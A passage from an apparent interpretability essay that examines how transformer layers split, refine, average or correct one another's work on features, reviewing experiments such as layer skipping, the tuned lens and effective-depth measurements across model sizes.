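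The residual stream also keeps features that the network has finished using. The theory matched the trained transformers best when each belief faded by half with every layer after its last use, which Doshi and colleagues attribute to the residual connections. An SAE trained on a late layer would therefore find partly erased features as well as partly built ones.

### Depth and spreading can vary separately

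Cunningham infers from a shallow hierarchy that single layers are hard to interpret. But a shallow hierarchy allows, but does not require, a network to spread each feature across several layers. The network could still compute each feature entirely within one layer, with different features in different layers.

A deep hierarchy also doesn't prevent a feature's computation from being spread over several layers. If the longest chain has as many steps as the network has layers, each step on that chain has only one layer available, but other features may have many more. A model might need all 32 of its layers for a long calculation, while "this text is in French" takes a step or two and could build up over ten layers. The limit on spreading is the number of layers between the point where a feature's inputs are ready and the point where a later layer first reads it. That number can be large for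 one feature and zero for another in the same network.

Depth and spreading therefore give four combinations, and each leads to a different result for a researcher who studies one MLP:

| Hierarchy | How the network builds each feature | What an analysis of one MLP would find |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | In one layer | Complete features of one level, computed from the level below |
| Shallow | In one layer | Complete features that have little to do with one another |
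| Deep | Over several layers | Parts of features from one stage of the computation, much like those in neighbouring MLPs |
| Shallow | Over several layers | Parts of many unrelated features, few of them complete |

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) comes close to an example of a deep hierarchy with each feature built in one layer. The researchers also generated 16-token sequences from a four-level tree, and they trained a four-block transformer to fill in missing symbols. They then froze its weights and trained probes to identify the symbols higher up in the tree. Probes on the first block could identify a token's parent, probes on the second block its grandparent as well, and so on, with accuracy dropping for levels above the block's number. The attention patterns showed the same order, with early blocks combining neighbouring tokens and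 later blocks combining larger groups. The order was harder to see for data with fewer levels, which left some blocks redundant. The probes were trained on the output of whole blocks, and the study did not test whether removing one MLP would stop a level from forming.

Cunningham considered two possible strategies for the pairs task. One was a shallow hierarchy, with features built in one layer, but the small network did not use it. A larger model could use this strategy by, for example, representing 3,200 athletes across 32 layers, with 100 athletes per layer and one neuron for each. Every neuron would have a clear meaning, but no layer would have a function beyond storing its 100 athletes, and a researcher could swap the contents of two layers without changing the information in the model. The features of a single MLP would be easy to interpret even though the hierarchy would be as shallow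 as possible.

Researchers have trained a network in which shallow features are spread over several layers and the function of each feature is known. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a network that computes a separate function of each of 100 input features. A single MLP of 50 neurons can learn the task, so no feature has to be computed before another. In a second version, the researchers split the 50 neurons into two consecutive MLPs of 25. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a follow-up, notes that this version learns to compute individual functions using neurons from both layers. Someone who studied only the first MLP would see 25 neurons that each help compute several functions, and would find only part of any given function.

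Both works deal with this by splitting the weights of the whole network into components that can each span more than one layer. The earlier method had trouble with more than two layers. The later one also succeeded on a network with 51 neurons in three MLPs and 102 input features. These networks have only half as many neurons as features, which strongly encourages features to share neurons, and sharing across layers is one form of superposition. A network with more neurons than it needs might behave differently.

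Large language models probably come closest to the last combination, a hierarchy of some depth in which groups of layers share each stage. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia models of different depths. The first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle, whatever the model's depth. The layers in between made smaller turns, and the average turn shrank roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. If deeper models used their extra layers to reach new levels of abstraction, we would not expect all their middle layers to do less than those of shallower models.

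Liu and colleagues suggest that layers form groups, each with its own function, and that a deeper model has larger groups rather than more functions. Each layer in a group approximates the same transformation with its own errors. If the errors are independent, averaging over ℓ layers reduces them in proportion to 1/√ℓ. The loss grows with the square of the error, so its depth-dependent part should shrink as 1/ℓ. The team fitted the loss of about 200 training runs from DeepMind's Chinchilla models and found that this part shrank as 1/ℓ^1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent. They acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same scaling.

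The size of an update also doesn't show what it contains. Successive layers in the Pythia models changed the residual stream in nearly unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues saw the same in small networks they had trained to average over their layers. But a model in which each layer finished its own unrelated features would also make small changes in unrelated directions, and a researcher could interpret its MLPs one at a time.

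## How several layers can share one computation

Layers can share the work on a feature in at least four ways. They can split one computation between them, refine the same prediction one after another, average out one another's errors, or undo part of what the layer below wrote. A researcher who studies a single MLP would learn something different in each case, and in some cases almost nothing.

### Splitting a computation between parallel layers

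Two adjacent MLPs look like consecutive steps, but they may be working side by side. Leave out attention and normalization, and write h for the residual stream below them. After both layers, the stream is

h + MLP₁(h) + MLP₂(h + MLP₁(h))

Only the term MLP₁(h) inside the second MLP puts the layers in sequence. Suppose that no neuron in MLP₂ reads the directions in which MLP₁ writes. Then that term has no effect, and the stream becomes

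h + MLP₁(h) + MLP₂(h)

which is exactly what one MLP with the neurons of both layers would produce. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe two such layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection through which the earlier can influence the later. If a circuit needs only one step and the model has layers to spare, they argue, it would be quite natural for the circuit to end up split between two layers. This is cross-layer superposition, and it needs the same surplus of layers that Cunningham's argument relies on.

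Later layers read only the sum of what the two layers wrote. Take a feature that should read 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent:

| Input | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 writes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Feature absent | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The sums are correct, but a researcher who records only layer 1 sees a positive signal both times and would conclude that the feature was present on both inputs, once strongly and once weakly. A threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 would separate these two inputs, but the training loss doesn't enforce that gap. On a third input, the feature might be present with 0.4 from layer 1 and 0.6 from layer 2. Layer 1 would then write the same number for a present feature and an absent one, and no threshold could separate them.

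A larger example starts from a circuit that Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed to compute the AND of every pair of inputs with far fewer neurons than pairs. Shi and colleagues explain that each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of inputs A and B, one averages the neurons that connect to both.

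Suppose that there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and that each neuron connects to a tenth of the inputs. The inputs form 499,500 pairs, and about 100 neurons connect to both members of any given pair. If A and B are active, all 100 fire and the average is 1. If A is active together with C but B is not, only the ten or so neurons that also connect to C fire, and the average is about 0.1. The scheme works as long as few inputs are active at once. (These numbers are only an illustration. The formal guarantee applies to enormous networks: for a million inputs, one factor in the required width is about 25 billion.)

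The 10,000 neurons can be spread at random across 20 MLPs, with one part of the residual stream reserved for the inputs and a separate part for the outputs. No MLP's output can then disturb another's input, so the network computes what a single large MLP would, but none of the ANDs belongs to a particular layer. Each MLP has 500 neurons, an average of about five for each pair. When A and B are both active, each MLP contributes about 0.05 of the AND's total output of 1. A given MLP has no neurons for more than 3,000 of the pairs.

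How interpretable one of these MLPs is depends on how many neurons it has per pair. A single neuron is almost useless for identifying a pair, because it fires for any of the 4,950 pairs among its 100 inputs. Five neurons firing together are decent evidence for A and B. Halfway up the network, the value in the stream would be about 0.5 when A and B are active and 0.05 when A and C are, which a probe could easily tell apart. If each pair had only one neuron every few layers, that value would be mostly noise, and an SAE trained there would probably find a mix of partly computed features.

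This construction is clean because the computation takes one step and nothing reads the result until it is complete. Chains of several steps run into a problem with noise. Consider a network with D neurons per layer that contains T small circuits with d neurons per layer each. If Td is larger than D, the circuits have to share neurons. Suppose that z circuits are active at a time. In the first layer, they leak into the inactive circuits that share their neurons, which causes an error of roughly √(zd/D). In the next layer, the disturbed inactive circuits leak back into the active ones. From layer 2 on, the error in the active circuits is roughly

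√((l − 1) · z · T · d² / D²)

where l is the layer. With 10,000 neurons per layer, 2,000 circuits ten neurons wide and five circuits active, the error is about 0.1 at layer 2 and 0.3 at layer 10, against a signal of about 1. Even this estimate assumes that ReLU's flat part blocks the noise in neurons that only inactive circuits use. Without that, the error would grow by a factor of √(Td/D), here about 1.4, at every layer. The number of circuits that fit therefore grows only with the square of D, whereas the number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially.

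The calculation is for MLP networks without a residual stream, so it carries over to transformers only loosely. But it suggests that a network can spread one step over many layers with little penalty, and that it adds noise when the next step reads a result that is still contaminated. If so, a feature should be cleanest, and easiest to interpret, just before the first layer that uses it. In their design for deeper circuits, Hänni and colleagues handle the noise by alternating layers that compute with layers that only clean up the result. Emulating a circuit of L layers then takes 2L layers, according to what Shi and colleagues call a proof sketch. Someone who studied a clean-up layer by itself would find that it computed no new feature.

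### Refining the same prediction

In iterative refinement, the layers depend on one another because each improves the state it receives from the previous one. The mathematical argument comes from research on ResNets, which are image classifiers with residual connections. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) examines how training affects a block whose output is added to a running state.

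Suppose that one stops the network after block j and applies the final readout directly to the state h_j, as the logit lens does. Call the resulting loss ℒ(h_j). The next block adds an update F_j, so h_{j+1} = h_j + F_j. If the update is small, a first-order expansion gives

ℒ(h_{j+1}) ≈ ℒ(h_j) + F_j · ∇ℒ(h_j)

where ∇ℒ(h_j) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Repeating this for every block from i to the top of an L-block network gives

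ℒ(h_L) ≈ ℒ(h_i) + Σ F_j · ∇ℒ(h_j), summed over j from i to L − 1

Training lowers the left-hand side, and it can do so by making the dot products on the right negative. Each update then moves the state slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. This resembles a step of gradient descent, except that it changes the activations for one input, whereas training changes the weights for all inputs.

The expansion shows what training encourages, but not every block has to behave this way, because only the sum over blocks has to be negative. One block could make the provisional prediction worse while it prepares a feature that a later block needs, as we would expect if the layers were building up a feature hierarchy level by level. Whether this happens has to be measured.

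Jastrzębski and colleagues computed the cosine between each block's update and the gradient in four ResNets trained on small photographs. The cosine was negative for every block, and most negative for the higher ones. In two of the networks, the first block's update was up to twice as long as the state it was added to, while the higher blocks made small changes. The higher blocks seemed to settle close cases. Among images for which a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer, the next block corrected a considerable share. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the lower blocks learn new representations and the higher blocks refine them. The two views of depth may therefore each be right about a different part of the same network.

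Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurement in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, using Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model, and about 16 million tokens of text. In every layer, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. As a chance baseline, they computed the cosines between pairs of 250 random vectors of the same size (8,388,608 entries). Only 5% of those cosines were below −0.0006, compared with virtually all of the model's.

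The consistent sign is more convincing than the comparison with random vectors, because chance alignments should be larger in a real model, whose updates occupy far fewer directions than random vectors. The effect also leaves most of each update unexplained. At a cosine of −0.05, the update is at an angle of about 93 degrees to the gradient, and only 0.25% of its squared length lies along the gradient. The rest could include features that matter only through what later layers do with them. Each cosine also covers a whole passage of 2,048 tokens (2,048 × 4,096 = 8,388,608 entries). A layer could therefore make the prediction worse for many individual tokens, as layer 1 does for the absent feature in the table above, and still have a negative cosine for the passage.

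The tuned lens provides further evidence for refinement. Differences in format between layers can make the logit lens misleading, so Belrose and colleagues trained a translator for each layer, a matrix A and a vector b, and applied the model's normalization and unembedding to Ah + b instead of h. With these translators, each successive layer gave better predictions of the next token. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, so neighbouring layers seem to store their predictions in similar formats.

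If layers refine a prediction in this way, the residual stream can be read at every depth as the model's provisional answer. The output of a single MLP still has a partial meaning. A researcher might find that the MLP in block 14 raises the probability of "Paris" from 40% to 55%. But the same update might be useless, or even harmful, if another layer had left the stream in a different state. The MLP may also contain no complete feature for Paris, much as no single layer settled the answer in Cunningham's small network.

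### Averaging over similar layers

Layers that make small updates may be averaging out errors rather than following a path. Liu and colleagues, who found small turns in the middle layers of Pythia models, distinguish three ways a network might use its depth. In "compositional assembly", each layer adds a level of abstraction. In "procedural assembly", the layers follow a smooth path in small steps, and a deeper network takes finer steps. In "ensemble averaging", which is their explanation of the Chinchilla results, similar layers cancel part of one another's errors.

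If layers add levels to the feature hierarchy, simple inputs should need fewer layers. To test this, Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer of the 24-layer Pythia-410m turned the residual stream for each token. For 99.6% of the tokens, the path was close to an ideal one that turns by 0.45 radians, about 26 degrees, at every middle layer. The other 0.4% stopped turning early, and those that the team checked were the first tokens of documents, which have no context to process. This is good evidence that the model uses its middle layers in much the same way on nearly all text. It is weaker evidence about whether those layers compute different things.

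To separate the other two regimes, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks (the students) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The teacher was a randomly initialized stack of 128 MLPs, each adding to a state of 32 numbers. The students had the same design but only 6 to 48 layers. In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so the state followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, so the state moved more like a random walk. They then fitted the rate at which the students' loss fell as their depth ℓ increased.

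A student that follows the smooth teacher's path in ℓ steps makes an error of about 1/ℓ² at each step, because it treats a short curved stretch as straight. If the errors are independent, ℓ of them add up to √ℓ · 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^1.5. The loss grows with the square of the error, so it should fall as 1/ℓ³. The random-walk teacher has no smooth path to follow, so the student can only make each layer approximate the whole transformation, and its loss should fall as 1/ℓ.

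The experiments matched both predictions, with one exception. For the random-walk teacher, the exponent stayed close to 1 in all conditions. For the smooth teacher, it reached 3 when the teacher's output probabilities were spread out, but fell to about 1 when they were sharply peaked, apparently because training was much slower and the students hadn't finished learning.

Going from 24 to 48 layers should therefore halve the depth-dependent part of the loss if layers average, and cut it to an eighth if they follow a smooth path. The exponent of 1.2 from the Chinchilla models fits averaging much better, and leaving out the first and last layers gives 1.1 ± 0.2. But an exponent near 1 could also mean that the models follow a smooth path but are not fully trained, as in the exceptional case. The evidence is also weaker because larger Chinchilla models are both deeper and wider, so the fit has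 to separate two parts of the loss that shrink together.

If layers share a computation by averaging, each MLP in the group computes the group's whole function with its own errors, so a researcher could learn roughly what the group does by studying one MLP. The researcher would still need to know where the group begins and ends, and might mistake the MLP's errors for features.

Liu and colleagues looked for such groups in Pythia-12B with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the embeddings of the landmark's name, which made the model fail, and then restored one hidden state at a time from the clean run. Restoring a state in either of two places recovered the answer. An early group of layers seems to retrieve what the model knows about the landmark, and a later group extracts the city. Within each group, the probability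 of "Seattle" fluctuated from layer to layer, which the team interprets as a sign that the knowledge is spread across the group. A single prompt is weak evidence, and restoring the whole residual stream cannot show which layers put the information there.

### Undoing part of what the layer below wrote

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers often systematically oppose each other, which none of the accounts so far predicts. For every layer i and token t, they defined the layer's contribution c_{i,t} as the sum of what its attention and MLP sublayers add to the residual stream. They computed the cosine between the contributions of every pair of layers and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens of WikiText.

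If layers only add information, these cosines should be about zero for unrelated contributions and positive when one layer reinforces another. The team found this for non-adjacent layers, but the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. These negative cosines appeared in five of seven families of open models (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi. They were strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. A cosine of −0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 102 degrees, which is easy to mistake for no relation, so the result need not conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that successive updates in Pythia are nearly unrelated.

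A cosine of −0.1 between the contributions of adjacent layers is unlikely to be chance. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries have a cosine of zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, so −0.1 is six standard deviations away. Real contributions vary less than random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared adjacent layers on *different* tokens. The standard deviation there was 0.033, which puts −0.1 at three standard deviations, and most of the corrections are stronger than that. The cosines for individual tokens and layers also form two clusters, one around −0.2 and a smaller one around +0.1. The team counted any value below −0.1 as a correction.

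Models learn this opposition during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through, visible in the middle layers after 21%, and stronger and more widespread after that. The number of corrections depends on the token. In text written by Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had 12.4 corrections on average and the word "sustainability" had 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, had some of the most corrections. Each token had roughly one more correction for every additional 1,000 tokens of text before it.

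MLPs seem to do most of the correcting. Attention outputs tended to agree with those of other attention sublayers, whereas MLP outputs opposed those of both the MLP in the layer below and the attention sublayer just before them. Someone interpreting such an MLP on its own may therefore find directions in its output that cancel something an earlier sublayer wrote and make sense only in relation to it.

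A negative cosine could still arise without any interaction, if both layers responded to the same input in opposite ways. To rule this out, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied layer i's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2 before layer i + 1 received it, and measured how layer i + 1 responded. Its opposition grew almost linearly with the factor. When they removed the contribution entirely, the cosine became positive, especially in the earlier layers, so layer i + 1 partly supplied what was missing.

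They next asked whether layer i + 1 shrinks everything that layer i wrote or removes only some of it. For a small change Δ in its input, the layer's output changes by roughly JΔ, where J is the layer's matrix of derivatives (its Jacobian). If Δ lies in a direction in which JΔ = λΔ, the stream after the layer changes by

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

With λ = −1 the change disappears completely, with λ = 0 it passes through unchanged, and with λ = 0.5 it grows by half. The team used a symmetrized version of J, which has perpendicular directions of this kind. For each of 50 pairs of layers that showed correction, they took the 50 directions in which layer i had written most strongly. The values of λ formed two clusters, one near −1 and a smaller one near 0.5. For 50 pairs without correction, there was a single peak at 0. Layer i + 1 therefore corrects selectively, canceling what layer i wrote along some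 directions and strengthening it along others.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, after gathering more context, removes the wrong ones. For example, at the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the two that don't fit. They did not test this, and nobody has yet shown that the cancelled directions correspond to features a person could name. They also considered a more mundane explanation: normalization removes information about the residual stream's length from each sublayer's input, so the sublayer writes too much and its output has to be corrected. They think this cannot fully explain the pattern, because it also appears in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize differently, and because the correction is selective.

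On this account, part of the meaning of a single layer's output is temporary. An SAE trained on the residual stream cannot distinguish a feature that will last from one that the next layer will cancel. Patrawala and colleagues think this may be why SAE features often fire on text that has little to do with their descriptions. But the effect is limited when the cosine between adjacent layers' outputs is −0.2. If the two outputs have equal length, the second cancels only about a fifth of the first, so most of what each layer writes survives.

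### Measurements that separate the four

The same pair of numbers can come from different arrangements. In the table near the start, layer 1 writes +0.4 for an absent feature and layer 2 writes −0.4. If the layers are parallel, layer 2 computes −0.4 from the original input and would write it whatever layer 1 did. If layer 2 is correcting layer 1, it writes −0.4 because it has read the +0.4. The way to find out is to remove layer 1's contribution from layer 2's input and see whether layer 2's output changes. Comparing probes trained on one layer's output with probes trained on the outputs of both gives further evidence:

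| How the layers share the work | Layer 2's output when layer 1's is missing | A probe on layer 1's output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Stays the same | May fail, although a probe on both layers succeeds |
| Refining | Pushes harder towards the answer | Partly succeeds |
| Averaging | Stays roughly the same | Succeeds, with more noise than a probe on both |
| Correcting | No longer opposes layer 1 | Finds features that layer 2 will cancel |

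By this test, the layers that Patrawala and colleagues studied cannot be purely parallel, since layer i + 1 responded strongly to changes in layer i. But their experiment does not clearly distinguish correction from refinement. Suppose that the right value for some feature is 1 and layer 1 overshoots to 1.2. A later layer that moves the value to 1 would then write −0.2. It would write +1 if layer 1's contribution were missing and −1.4 if that contribution were doubled. These outputs lie on a straight line through positive and negative values, as the team observed. This example also fits an eigenvalue of −1, because the final value would not depend on what layer 1 wrote. Telling the two apart would require checking, token by token, whether layer 1's update improves the provisional prediction or makes it worse.

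Removing a layer's contribution can make two layers that work in parallel look as if they depended on each other. Later parts of a model often compensate for a missing component, and they may do so even if they would normally ignore it. Smaller interventions are safer. When Patrawala and colleagues changed a layer's contribution by less than 10%, the linear approximation was off by only about 5%, so the network was probably still behaving much as it normally does.

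Probes trained on the residual stream cannot distinguish the four arrangements, because each can make a feature easier to read from one layer to the next. A layer that only amplifies a feature already computed by earlier layers can have the same effect.

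## Do later layers build on earlier ones?

If each layer adds a level of features, later layers should depend on earlier ones. Researchers first tested this crudely, by deleting a layer and checking whether the network still worked.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from two trained image classifiers. In a 15-layer VGG, where each layer takes input only from the layer below, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer ResNet made of 54 residual blocks, deleting one block barely changed accuracy, unless it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. The error rate was still only about 0.2 with ten blocks missing, and it rose smoothly as the researchers deleted more blocks or shuffled their order.

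Veit and colleagues explained this by treating the network as a collection of paths. A signal can go through or around each block, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. A typical path through the 110-layer network is about 55 layers long, but most of the gradient during training came from paths of 10 to 34 layers. They concluded that the network behaves like an ensemble of much shallower networks. However, the paths are not really separate, because each block applies its nonlinear function to the sum of everything below it.

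Transformers are similarly robust. Belrose and colleagues removed each of the 32 blocks of Pythia 6.9B in turn, and only removing the first did serious damage. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single blocks from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and swapped neighbouring blocks. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and most of the damage came from changes to the first and last blocks. Swapping two middle blocks did less harm than deleting one, which Lad and colleagues took as a sign that some operations can run in either order. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found that blocks can run in parallel for some kinds of problem.

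A model can remain accurate after losing a layer even if its layers depend on one another, because neighbouring layers may do the same job and later layers may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer caused another to make up for it. Normalization also compensates, since removing a component's output often reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalization then scales up what is left. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), this rescaling makes up for around 30% of the direct effect of a deleted attention head. A small loss of accuracy therefore understates what the deleted layer does and is weak evidence about whether later layers use its output.

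### How much each layer changes the stream

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the later layers as well as the output. They found that layers in the first half of a model depend on one another, while layers in the second half depend little on one another but still matter for the output. Most of the evidence comes from running the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. They chose arithmetic because earlier studies had found it unusually sensitive to missing layers.

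Write h_l for the residual stream entering layer l, and c_l for everything that the layer's attention and MLP add to it, so that c_l = h_{l+1} − h_l. The relative size of the layer's contribution is

|c_l| / |h_l|

where the bars denote the length of a vector. We would expect this ratio to fall with depth. The stream gets longer as layers add to it, while normalization keeps the input to each sublayer at a standard size. Training could make up for this with larger weights in the later layers, but most training methods penalize large weights. Such a decline should be gradual, however. In Llama 3.1 70B the ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention.

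A small update can still carry a new feature. Suppose the residual stream is a vector with 4,096 entries and a length of 100. Its component along a random direction is then typically about 100/√4096 ≈ 1.6. If a layer adds a vector of length 5 along such a direction, the stream changes by only 5%, but the new feature is about three times as strong as the typical background component, so a neuron in a later layer could detect it.

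Csordás and colleagues also measured the direction of each update with the cosine

cos(c_l, h_l) = (c_l · h_l) / (|c_l| |h_l|)

They read a cosine near zero as a sign that the layer writes a new feature, a negative cosine as a sign that it erases features, and a positive cosine as a sign that it strengthens features already in the stream. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive again around the middle, at the same place where the relative size dropped.

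The researchers point out two problems with this reading. If features overlap in superposition, a new feature need not be at right angles to the stream. An update may also mix strengthening with new features. For example, an update with a part of length 1 along the stream and a part of length 3 in a new direction at right angles to it has a cosine of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with the stream. This looks like strengthening, although the new direction accounts for nine-tenths of the update's squared length.

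### Skipping a layer and watching the others

The most direct evidence comes from an intervention. Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with layer s skipped, so that layer s + 1 received the stream exactly as it had entered layer s. For every later layer l they computed

change in layer l = |c_l − c̄_l| / |c_l|

where c̄_l is what layer l adds when the model has skipped layer s. A value of 0 means that layer l writes the same vector with or without layer s. They took the largest value over all positions and prompts, because a model might need some late layers only for an occasional deep computation. For the effect on the output, they measured the length of the difference between the two vectors of next-token probabilities.

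Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers a great deal. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less, but it changed the output about as much. Second-half layers therefore seem to make important contributions that are mostly independent of one another, as we would expect if they split a computation between them or averaged over similar versions of it.

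Since the researchers took the largest change at any position, the low values in the second half are convincing for these ten problems. But a pair of layers that interact on one text in a thousand would probably not show up in so small a sample. The size of the updates also explains part of the difference between the halves. If a late layer adds only 5% to the stream, skipping it changes the next layer's input by about 5%, so the next layer may respond weakly even if it uses what the late layer added. Scaling each layer's contribution to a common size before removing it would make the comparison fairer.

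The large changes in the first half could come from layers building features on one another, or from the corrections between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found, mostly in the first two-thirds of a model. The negative cosines in the first half of Llama also fit the second explanation.

In a second version, Csordás and colleagues picked a position partway through the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. This tests whether the model reuses the layer's results at later tokens. Apart from a few layers near the top, layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because the output of layer 70 at one token can reach other tokens only through the few attention sublayers above it. But that would produce a gradual decline, and they found a sharp one near the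 middle.

The split between the halves also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. It was weaker in the 8B and 14B versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly used one another's results from earlier tokens until about layer 40, where a single layer moved most of the accumulated information to later positions. This suggests that not every model composes features in its first half.

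In the second half of Llama, the output of a single MLP hardly depends on neighbouring layers, so it should be possible to describe the MLP in terms of features already in the residual stream by the middle of the network. But its output is one of many terms that together determine the prediction, and the experiment does not show whether it has a meaning of its own.

Csordás and colleagues also looked for direct links between pairs of layers. They subtracted an earlier layer's contribution from the input of one later layer at a time, without letting the change spread to the layers above. Most pairs showed little effect, but a few showed a strong one, including some that pass information between tokens, as in the two-step mechanism that continues a repeated sequence. The layers in these pairs were not always close together.

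### Does a deeper model compute anything new?

To see what the second half of the network does if it doesn't build new features for later layers, Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer and compared its prediction with the model's final one. They measured the KL divergence, which is how much two probability distributions differ, and the overlap between the five most likely tokens. The logit lens prediction began to approach the final one around the middle of the network, at the same depth as the other changes. They concluded that the second half mainly refines the probability distribution for the next token.

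The logit lens is weak evidence by itself. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. But the skipping experiments, which do not use the lens, place the transition at about the same depth.

Csordás and colleagues then compared a shallow model with a deeper one. They used the 1.5B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5, which have 28 and 48 layers, and trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one, 1,344 maps in all. If h_l is the stream at layer l of the large model and g_m the stream at layer m of the small one, the error of the map f_{lm} is

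error = |h_l − f_{lm}(g_m)| / |h_l|

Layers in the two models matched best at the same relative depth. A layer halfway up one model corresponded best to a layer halfway up the other, as if the deeper model had stretched the same computation over more layers. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new computations, the small model should have had no good match for them.

The diagonal shows where the match is best, but not how much the larger model computes that the smaller one doesn't. The error is measured relative to the length of the whole stream, so a new feature that takes up little of that length would hardly affect it. The result also comes from a single pair of models.

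The same team tested whether longer chains of reasoning use later layers. For each layer l they averaged the effect of skipping it on all later layers at later tokens, called this e_l, and computed a depth score

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

which is the average layer number weighted by importance. The score should rise if harder questions need later layers. It stayed flat as the number of hops increased in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions, and as the difficulty increased in MATH, a set of competition problems. But it is a blunt measure. If 40 layers matter equally, d is 20.5, and if another hop brings two more layers into use, d rises only to 21.5. With 20 examples at each level, a change of that size would be easy to miss.

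For individual prompts, Csordás and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one token with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to find the layer after which the answer no longer depended on that token. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, every token remained important until about the middle of the network. If the model had solved the problem step by step, the numbers used in later steps should have stayed important for longer. Their two-hop example was less clear.

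### Effective depth across model sizes

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to summarize these transitions with one number, the effective depth. They estimated it in three ways: the layer where the cosine between the update and the stream turns from negative to positive, the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence falls below half of its maximum, and the layer where the top-five overlap first exceeds 0.3. The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, with the fraction of total depth in brackets.

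| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Divergence halves | Overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
| 7B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
| 14B | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) | 45 (0.96) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

Measured by the cosine, the transition comes about 70 to 75% of the way through the layers, whatever the model's size. Like the diagonal in the linear maps, this stable ratio suggests that a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. If the feature hierarchy had a fixed depth and the model completed it as early as possible, the transition would stay near layer 20 and the ratio would fall as layers were added. Hu and colleagues found that the ratio was no higher in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, or on harder tasks.

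But the three estimates disagree. For the 14B model they give 32, 41 and 45 layers out of 48, which leaves between 3 and 16 layers after the transition. Some values also vary widely between tasks. By the same logit-lens measure, one 1.5B model had an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K and 24 on competition problems, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of layers, so the comparison covers only three depths. More fundamentally, none of the estimates measures whether later layers depend on earlier ones. The researchers repeated the skipping experiment and again found that the second half had much less influence on later layers, but they did not turn this result into a number.

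The ratio also varies with how a transformer is trained. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), models that started shallow and gained layers during training had higher depth scores in nearly every test than models trained at full depth from the start. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic and found that they used more of their layers when the training loss covered only the answers and not the unpredictable questions. That comparison used only four examples, but it suggests a possible reason for the pattern in large models, which may devote many layers to getting the probabilities right because most of their training text is hard to predict.

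Those extra layers still help. Across 132 base models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark scores even after controlling for width. Spreading a computation over more layers could improve it without adding levels to the feature hierarchy, for example by averaging errors, as Liu and colleagues proposed.

### Guessing, then refining

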